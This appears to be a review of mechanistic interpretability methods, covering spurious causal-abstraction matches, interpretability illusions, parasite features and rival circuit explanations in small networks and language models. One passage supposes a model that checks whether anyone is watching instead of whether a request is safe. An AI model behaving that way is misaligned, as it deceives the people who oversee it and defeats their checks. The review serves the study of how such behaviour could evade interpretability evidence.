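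In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, they could no longer match the random language model, but they could still match the trained model perfectly with a RevNet and reasonably well with a linear map. The maps were also hard to train. Scores often stayed low for thousands of steps before jumping, and in one of five training runs of the largest model, the map never matched the model to the algorithm, although the model had learned the task.

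Both statements can therefore be true. Learning a false match is easy when the algorithm has one or two yes-or-no variables and the test inputs resemble the training inputs. With the maps tested, it was not possible when the variable was a whole object. The second result offers little reassurance, because a safety researcher might well look for a yes-or-no variable such as "this request is harmful". Testing with new names did distinguish the trained model from the random one, which supports making generalisation part of the standard.

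### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss whatever the network encodes non-linearly. But if they also allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and a perfect score may be no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

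Allowing only linear maps is the simplest solution, and the experiments give it some support. Linear maps distinguished the planted algorithms, and on IOI their scores rose roughly as the model's performance did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also do part of the task. And since the restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, researchers can't use the results to test that hypothesis.

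The three-pair task shows how this could mislead a researcher. In networks that had not been trained towards either algorithm, simpler maps matched the second algorithm increasingly well in the last two layers, then less well as training continued, while RevNets kept matching it almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may first have stored the variables in a simple form and later in a non-linear one. A researcher using only linear maps would conclude that the network had stopped using the algorithm. That might be right, but the scores alone can't settle it, because RevNets also match algorithms that a network doesn't use.

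Another approach is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable on its own, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Some researchers controlled for how much a probe could memorise, and others measured how its accuracy changed with its complexity or how briefly they could describe the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved that debate.

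Causal abstraction has no rule for weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. If a linear map scores 0.85, a one-layer RevNet 0.95 and an eight-layer RevNet 1.00, the theory doesn't determine which best describes the network. Reporting all three scores, along with the same three for an untrained copy, would at least show how much of the match came from training. On IOI, for example, eight layers were enough at every stage, so it is more informative that one layer was enough after training. This still doesn't prove that the model uses the variable, since training may have only made the answer easier to steer.

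Theories from outside interpretability could also narrow the choice. Linguists have independent reasons to think that choosing between "is" and "are" involves a variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, so an algorithm with that variable deserves more attention than one invented to fit the data. But this restricts only the algorithms, not the maps. If every algorithm on a linguist's shortlist matches the network perfectly, the experiment doesn't help choose between them. A language model might also handle grammar in a way that no linguist has proposed.

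Researchers can instead use outside theory to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two possibilities from philosophy. One is to admit only "natural" parts of a system as candidates, and the other is to start from a separate account of what each part represents. They point out that either would need a justification beyond the standard of manipulation and control, because the strange maps meet that standard perfectly. With such a map, an experimenter can set each variable without disturbing the others and get the answer that the algorithm predicts.

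### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements an algorithm if it matches it under any invertible map, but they think this may explain little. They compare the theorem with results such as Conant and Ashby's, and Richens and Everitt's, which derive internal structure from good performance. People usually welcome those results, although the results don't restrict the mapping either. The new theorem can also be read positively, with its proof as a recipe for controlling a network through any chosen algorithm.

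The two-switch example makes that control look less impressive. We could steer the network only because we had already worked out the algorithm's answer for every mixture and built it into the map. Doing the same for a large model would require a table too large for anyone to write down.

Researchers usually want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't observed, or after further training, not just to understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs. In the more useful half of their proposal, Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to parts that are native to how the system works, so that the system treats a new input as it treated the old ones. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

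This position is coherent, but it makes "implements" a much weaker claim. Two algorithms could give the same answers, one by checking whether a request is safe and the other by checking whether anyone is watching. On this view, a model that meets the theorem's conditions implements both. A developer who reported only the first would be telling the truth, but a regulator would learn little more than that the model gives those answers.

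### A plain map with the wrong cause

Banning complicated maps does not rule out every false account. Suppose a smoke alarm has two sensors whose readings, 0 or 1, always match during testing. A relay copies the first sensor and the siren copies the relay, so the second sensor has no effect on the siren.

Someone proposes that the second sensor controls the relay and the relay controls the siren. This account has the wrong sensor, but it passes every test described here. The map is simple, since each variable in the account corresponds to one component of the alarm. On both test inputs, the account gives the right values for the sensor, the relay and the siren. It also correctly predicts that the siren will sound if an engineer forces the relay to 1 while the sensors read 0, and that it will go silent if the engineer forces the relay to 0 while they read 1.

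The mistake appears when the sensors disagree. If the first reads 1 and the second reads 0, the account predicts silence but the siren sounds. Restricting the account to cases in which the sensors agree makes all its predictions correct, but the second sensor still isn't the cause in those cases, and an engineer who trusted the account would repair the wrong part.

Setting the two sensors separately would expose the error, and this is easy with an alarm that has only two. The same problem arises in a language model when two features happen to occur together in every test prompt. A researcher has to suspect that one could occur without the other before writing a prompt that separates them.

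## Can a match found with a simple linear map be spurious?

In the experiments with planted algorithms, linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one, while more flexible maps mostly did not. But a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be spurious even when the map is linear, because the map can create a match by combining two directions that are separate in the network, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output.

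Suppose a language model stores two coordinates, gender and number, when it reads the subject of a sentence. The gender coordinate is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The number coordinate alone determines the verb, which is "are" if the coordinate is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). Both subjects are singular, so the model continues both with "is".

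A researcher could also test an absurd algorithm, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", by patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with the man as the base and the woman as the source. The source minus the base is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that component to the base gives (0, 0.5). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are", as the algorithm predicts. Patching along the diagonal changes both coordinates equally, so the difference in gender changes the number coordinate too.

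| Base | Source | Activations after patching | Model's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
| woman | man | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| man | man | (−1, −0.5) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (1, −0.5) | is | are |

The trick fails when both subjects are feminine, because patching then changes nothing and the unpatched model never follows "The woman" with "are". So the example covers only pairs from different classes, and a researcher who tested only those would report an IIA of 100%. Adding same-class pairs exposes the error here, but would not if the algorithm already gave the model's answers on ordinary inputs.

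### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe an extreme form of this problem, which they call an interpretability illusion. It combines a disconnected direction, where activations differ between inputs but nothing later in the network uses them, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same activation on every ordinary input. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum does, because the difference in the disconnected part pushes the dormant part to a new value.

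Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always x. Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But the second patch produces this output by activating the second neuron, which is always 0 without patching.

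Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction that records which name comes first, searching both the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

The block is a likely place for an illusion because it has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations (2,304) therefore lie in the null space of its output weights, so changes along them don't affect the block's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name (100% would remove it on average) and how often the model switched to the other name.

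| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the block slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of this effect, as expected of an illusion. The direction in the running total kept most of its effect without its null-space part, and Makelov and colleagues present it as an example of the method working properly.

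They found the same pattern when patching facts, such as which city a landmark is in. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. This could explain the odd earlier finding that researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Is it wrong to use the null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions in which activations vary depend on the inputs and need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next weights. A direction can therefore have a null-space part and still be the one the network uses.

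They illustrate this with the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching along the remainder alone gives only 1.8, so the test makes the correct neuron look illusory.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder shorter than a unit vector. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to unit length would widen the gap, but rescaling closes the gap, because the output becomes 5. The supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too, since its remainder points the same way. So the example shows that a properly scaled test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, but not that it rejects good ones.

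Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point about the toy network. Rotating its hidden layer puts the "illusory" direction in the third neuron's role, so which of the two is called faithful is a matter of convention. They reply that a rotation with the same effect in a transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as the block and the running total. Their argument therefore assumes that these components are meaningful units.

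The two groups obtained similar numbers for GPT-2 but interpreted them differently. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 4% in the block and 70% in the running total. They regard 4% as a failure to find any structure, since they routinely see much higher values, such as 85% in an earlier study of another model. They add that if the probability of the correct name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for that name would fall by about half, but its answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so an intervention on one of them that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

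The evidence from experiments on facts is weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say this tests only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and point out that there is no reason to expect a direction fitted to one pair to work on any other.

Wu and colleagues say they would welcome a well-supported case of the effect as evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network can be made to do. But a pathway that only an experimenter can activate does not explain how GPT-2 arrives at "Mary" on ordinary sentences.

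### Activations that the model never produces

Patching a dormant direction gives it a value it never has in ordinary use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often have this effect. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods, including a version of DAS, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

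Such a shift may be harmless. For example, a change in the null space of all later layers cannot invalidate a claim about the model's output, though it could invalidate one about individual neurons. A shift is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs do not activate.

They construct a small network that adds the activations of three units to get a score, and any positive score means class A. They take the activations for two class B inputs and add the average difference between the classes to each. Both scores become positive, which seems to confirm that the difference encodes the class. But for one of the inputs, the entire score comes from a unit that no natural input activates. If they move the patched activations back to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, that unit switches off and the answer is no longer A.

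The damage may appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch lowers the context signal threshold for triggering a third answer, C, from 1 to 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would notice nothing wrong.

Grant and colleagues suggest training DAS to keep each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In artificial data with known features, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. However, a shorter distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, and they have no general method for identifying harmful shifts. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism (2026)* points out that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows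 which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

### Parasite features

In the opening example, the model uses the number coordinate every time it reads a plural subject, so the coordinate is neither dormant nor unusual. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) study this less conspicuous problem in *Parasite Features*. Some of them had also proved the result for arbitrary maps.

Suppose we take an ordinary English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but whose output connects to nothing. The new model gives exactly the same outputs as the old one. Yet a linear map can combine the unused neuron with the direction that controls verb number, so that patching gender changes the verb. Real models often contain directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, even without a neuron added for this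 purpose.

Their definitions use the dot product, which measures how far a list of activations h extends along a direction.

- **Discriminative direction:** a unit vector d that separates inputs with some feature from inputs without it. For some threshold t > 0, d·h is above t for every input with the feature and below −t for every input without it.
- **Steering direction:** a unit vector s that controls some output behaviour. For some threshold u > 0, the output follows one rule whenever s·h is above u and another whenever it is below −u.
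- **Parasite feature:** a match in which the alignment map uses differences along d to move activations along s, although the two directions are causally independent in the model.

The theorem states that an invertible linear map can match the network to an algorithm that combines the input feature with the output behaviour. It makes three assumptions: a steering direction exists, a discriminative direction exists, and the classes are sufficiently separated. The last one requires that d and s do not lie along the same line, and that

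gap / spread > (max + u) / 2t.

Here, gap is the smallest distance between the size of any natural value of s·h and the threshold u. Spread is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same class, and max is the largest size that s·h naturally reaches.

The proof works because a linear map can read along one direction and write along another. When d and s are perpendicular, the map measures the difference between source and base along d, multiplies it by a number λ, and adds the result along s. λ must be large enough that differences between classes change the output, but small enough that differences within a class do not. The inequality guarantees that such a λ exists.

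For example, suppose the gender coordinate varies between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine subjects and between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine ones, while the number coordinate is always −0.5. If we set t to 0.8 and u to 0.1, the gap is 0.4, the spread is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.5. The left side of the inequality is then 2 and the right side is 0.375, so any λ between them works. If λ is 1, patching from a feminine subject into a masculine one raises the number coordinate by at least 1.8, which makes the verb plural. Patching between two feminine subjects changes it by at most 0.2, which is too little to matter.

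The second result reveals a gap in the proof. For pairs from the same class, Sutter and colleagues show that the patch doesn't push activations across a threshold, and they assume that the unpatched output already agreed with the algorithm. This assumption holds for a model that adds correctly but not for feminine subjects in the gender task, so for those subjects the proof covers only pairs from different classes.

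They prove a similar theorem for rotations, which must read and write along the same direction and so cannot amplify a difference. Its conditions are stricter, since the threshold t must exceed max + u and activations must vary little within each class compared with the gap, but the example still meets them. (The written proof subtracts the steering direction instead of adding it, which would reverse the answers, but changing the sign fixes this.) Restricting DAS to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but does not rule them out.

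### Gender controlling number in Pythia-1b

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features in trained models. Each map rotates all the activations, then applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the coordinates. They patched only one of those two.

They first tried the absurd rule from the opening example on Pythia-1b, training on 400 pairs of sentences and testing on another 50. They also included same-gender pairs, for which the patch was supposed to leave the odds of each verb unchanged. Measuring changes in the odds avoids the problem that the model never prefers "are" after "The woman" to begin with.

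With the new maps, gender strongly controlled the verb in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with the new maps and 2.03 with rotations. The score is the logarithm of the change in odds, so patching multiplied the odds of the intended verb over the other by about 17 and 8, respectively. In GPT-2 medium, rotations (2.53) did as well as the new maps (2.46). Sutter and colleagues leave open whether those rotations had also found parasites.

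A similar experiment shows that testing on held-out vocabulary doesn't necessarily expose the problem. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to judge their sentiment. The researchers trained a map to associate entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives not seen in training, patching between the two topics made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map generalised because the model also separates food from entertainment for these new words, although the topic shouldn't determine the sentiment.

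### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so a spurious match suggesting that it does would do little harm. A spurious match for the carry in two-digit addition could do more harm, because the MIB benchmark includes the carry as a variable that a model might plausibly compute. A model that used the carry would add the units, add the tens, and increase the tens digit by one if the units came to more than 9.

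Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, but researchers had been unable to match the carry variable with a rotation. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, patching only the carry from the source into the base should change the model's answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible map on 34,400 pairs and obtained strong control over the answer, especially at layer 20.

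The high score for 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry, though a researcher could easily report it as the discovery of one. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to make the same variable change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. With an amount of 7, for instance, patching the carry out of 27 + 64 should give 84 instead of 91. No sensible method of addition works like this. These results don't prove that the match for 10 is spurious, since a real carry could exist alongside the other nine matches.

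The two-dimensional subspace that the map found at layer 20 is enough to control the answer, but the model can add almost as well without it. Ablating the subspace left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after ablating ten random subspaces of the same size.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could also explain the small drop, since other components may compensate for the missing subspace. They therefore call the drop strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace. A model that stored the carry in several places would also lose little accuracy if one copy were removed. They report no comparable ablation for a feature known to be faithful, which would have shown how large a drop to expect. Ablation doesn't help in the gender task, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

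### What the geometry reveals

With only two coordinates, Sutter and colleagues could map what the intervention does. They chose evenly spaced points across the plane, moved a random test prompt's activations to each one, and recorded how the output changed.

For both parasites, the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations from one class to the other along that diagonal didn't change the output. The output changed only when the researchers moved activations along the other diagonal, which in the addition task took them into regions where the answer rose or fell by 10. The map had combined a direction that separated the prompts with a different direction that changed the answer.

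The control was the same analysis applied to ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1b, where "key" should lead to "is" and "keys" to "are". The score at the best layer was 4.3. This time, the singular prompts lay in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and the plural prompts lay in the region for plural verbs. A single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the verb. The perpendicular directions in the other tasks are therefore unlikely to be just an artefact of the plotting method, although one faithful example can't show how often the diagnosis would be wrong.

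Perpendicular directions do not by themselves show that a match is spurious. A network could store the carry along one direction and have a later layer use it to change the answer along another. It is more informative to test whether moving only along the direction that distinguishes the variable's values changes the output. But the output could stay the same because the network has a second copy of the variable elsewhere.

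### What "causally independent" leaves open

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues explain this only informally, as the directions operating independently within the model. They propose two conditions for independence and say that either should usually be sufficient but neither is necessary. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, so a competent model should process them separately. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

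The gender task clearly meets the condition about training data, because English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender, but the carry task doesn't, because a carry should increase the answer by 10. The case against the carry therefore depends on the experiments. The geometry, the small effect of ablation and the other nine amounts together make it likely that this match is parasitic. As Sutter and colleagues point out, they don't rule out that Llama computes a carry elsewhere or represents it non-linearly.

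The theorem doesn't settle whether a match is parasitic either, because none of its three assumptions concerns causal independence. Both faithful and parasitic features can satisfy them. Showing that a match is parasitic requires separate evidence that the model doesn't use the discriminative direction to produce the behaviour, and no general test for that exists yet.

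## Can several different mechanisms pass the same tests?

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. Without identifiability, several explanations pass the same tests, and the tests give no reason to choose between them. This problem differs from a spurious match, which is a fault in one explanation.

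In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into a "where", the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and a "what", the algorithm that this part carries out. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but disagree about the "where" or the "what".

### One network, two circuits

The following hand-made network computes exclusive or (XOR), so it should answer "yes" when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

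h1 = ReLU(A + B)  
h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)  
h3 = ReLU(A − B)  
h4 = ReLU(B − A)

The output is y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3 + h4, and the network answers "yes" if y is greater than 0.5.

| A, B | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | y without h3 and h4 | y without h1 and h2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
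| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons h1 and h2 still answer every question correctly when h3 and h4 are removed, and h3 and h4 do the same when h1 and h2 are removed. The first pair checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The second pair checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. The two circuits share no neurons and follow different algorithms.

The "what" of the second circuit is also ambiguous. Because h3 and h4 are never both 1 on ordinary inputs, the final step could be checking whether at least one is 1 or whether exactly one is. An interchange intervention that copies h3 from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) makes both neurons 1. The circuit then outputs "yes", so the final step checks whether at least one is 1.

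Intervening on the whole network shows that neither circuit fully explains the network's behavior. Copying h1 from (0, 0) into (0, 1) sets h1 to 0, so an account based on the first circuit predicts "no". The network still answers "yes" because h4 is 1. The best account is that the network does both calculations and adds the results.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they went layer by layer and tried every way of dividing each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron behaved like a logic gate. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for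 groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---:|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Logic-gate interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 1 | 2 of 2 tested |
| Mappings from these algorithms to neurons with an IIA of 1 | 159 |

The number of interpretations overstates how many different mechanisms there are. For a second XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the last gate. One computes "not P" and the other "Q and not P", where P and Q are the previous layer's values. These gates disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. An intervention that sets both to 0 could distinguish them, as in the hand-made network. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence because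 they had already passed interchange tests.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

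Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a large model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 or whether other neurons would do as well. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) responded with an exhaustive search of pretrained language models. The search was feasible because it was limited to 12 neurons at a time, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets.

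In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the logit difference between the right and wrong options (the margin) by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group also reduced the margin on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

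These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average magnitude of about 2.5. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular city. Many smaller groups passed the same weak test. For eight of the ten questions, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced at least half of the full group's effect.

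The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba. Yavuz took activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied them into the run on the full question. The answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

| Model | Question chains tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of smallest flipping subset | Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets |
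|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Copying activations from a different chain's question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92% in the median chain. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer and doesn't depend on Simba in particular.

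Two disjoint subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without being two different mechanisms. Suppose the margin is 4 and each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1. Any five neurons will flip the answer, and there are many ways to choose two separate groups of five, although all 12 neurons do the same thing. The data roughly resemble this example. A sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down somewhat, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, and identified the disjoint subsets from the margin without checking what text the model would generate.

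So the study shows that a group of neurons that changes the answer is often larger than it needs to be. It provides less evidence about rival algorithms, because it doesn't explain what the neurons in any of the subsets compute.

### A dispute over group multiplication

Two teams proposed rival algorithms for the same kind of network, which was small enough for both teams to examine completely. It has one hidden layer with 128 neurons. Its task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as the group S5. Given two rearrangements, the network must name the one that has the same effect as doing both in order.

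Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that it multiplies matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

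tr(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c⁻¹)).

Here ρ is the representation, c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because c⁻¹ then undoes the combined effect of a and b exactly.

They had four kinds of evidence. In their main network, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output logits. The lookup tables used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as those two representations need. They could extract the product matrices from the hidden layer almost without error. When they removed the directions that carry the product in the larger representation, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing all the information about a and b individually did no harm.

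In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and examined each neuron individually. The signal a neuron received from each input usually took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In the simplest case, a coset is all the rearrangements that share one property, such as moving object 5 to first place.

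In one of their examples, a neuron tests whether a and b together move object 5 to first place. The rearrangement applied first moves object 5 to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to first place, so object 5 ends up first only if j equals k. The neuron's input is the sum of two numbers. The number for k is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when k is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the number for j follows the same list with the opposite sign. If j and k are both 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If j is 2 and k is 1, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2, so object 5 does not end up first. If j is 1 and k is 2, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect this mismatch. There are 25 such facts, one for each object and place, and together they identify the answer.

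Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits this account equally well. Suppose the right answer is BACDE. The wrong answer BADCE has three objects in the right place, so it shares three of the right answer's five facts. In the larger representation, an answer's trace score is the number of correctly placed objects minus one, so BADCE scores 2 and the right answer scores 4. Counting shared facts and computing traces therefore give the same ranking of all 120 possible answers. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between the two.

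The matrices in the hidden layer are ambiguous for a similar reason. If we write the 25 facts as a five-by-five grid, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the grid is a matrix that represents the combined rearrangement. Researchers could therefore also extract product matrices from a network that tests the facts one at a time, and that network would also fail if they removed those matrices.

To test their own account, Stander and colleagues changed the networks in ways for which it makes clear predictions.

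| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the hidden layer | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The two sign-reversal tests don't distinguish the coset account from matrix multiplication, because the results fit both. In the coset account, two numbers that cancel still cancel when both change sign. In matrix multiplication, reversing the signs of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, and reversing one gives the right answer the lowest score instead of the highest.

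The absolute value is more informative. It lets one neuron detect mismatches in both directions, so the coset account predicts an improvement. The loss did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't predict this, but it doesn't clearly rule it out either, because Chughtai and colleagues worked out explicitly how ReLU performs the multiplication only for one-by-one matrices.

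The coset account of how the hidden layer gets its result is better supported than the matrix multiplication account. The best evidence is the pattern in individual neurons, which we would have no reason to expect if the hidden layer multiplied matrices. When Stander and colleagues deleted the neurons that lacked the pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. Neurons for the same coset also had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 81.4%, while neurons for different but related subgroups had a correlation of about zero. Except in the one-by-one case, they found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

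The ρ-sets used in a later paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), connect the two accounts. The paper pairs each basic representation of S5 with a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only swap among themselves. For the larger representation in Chughtai's main network, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, and the corresponding cosets are those of the subgroup that leaves one object in place. A neuron can therefore read its input from a representation matrix and still take one value per coset. Both teams could be right about what the network looks up, so their main disagreement is about the hidden layer.

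### Are the accounts really rivals?

Two teams' accounts can differ because they describe a system at different levels. "The hidden layer contains the product matrix" describes a result, and "the neurons test where each object ends up" describes a way of reaching it, so both can be true. The teams contradict each other only when one claims that the network reaches the result by multiplying matrices and the other denies it.

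Méloux and colleagues accept that science often needs several explanations of the same thing, for different purposes or at different levels. They fixed the purpose and the level in advance so this could not account for their results. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

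That reply works only if the explanations serve every purpose people have for them equally well, and an explanation that is good enough for predicting answers can be useless for removing a capability. In the hand-made XOR network, an engineer who wants to disable the calculation might find the circuit of h1 and h2, confirm that it has zero error, and delete it. The network would still answer every question correctly.

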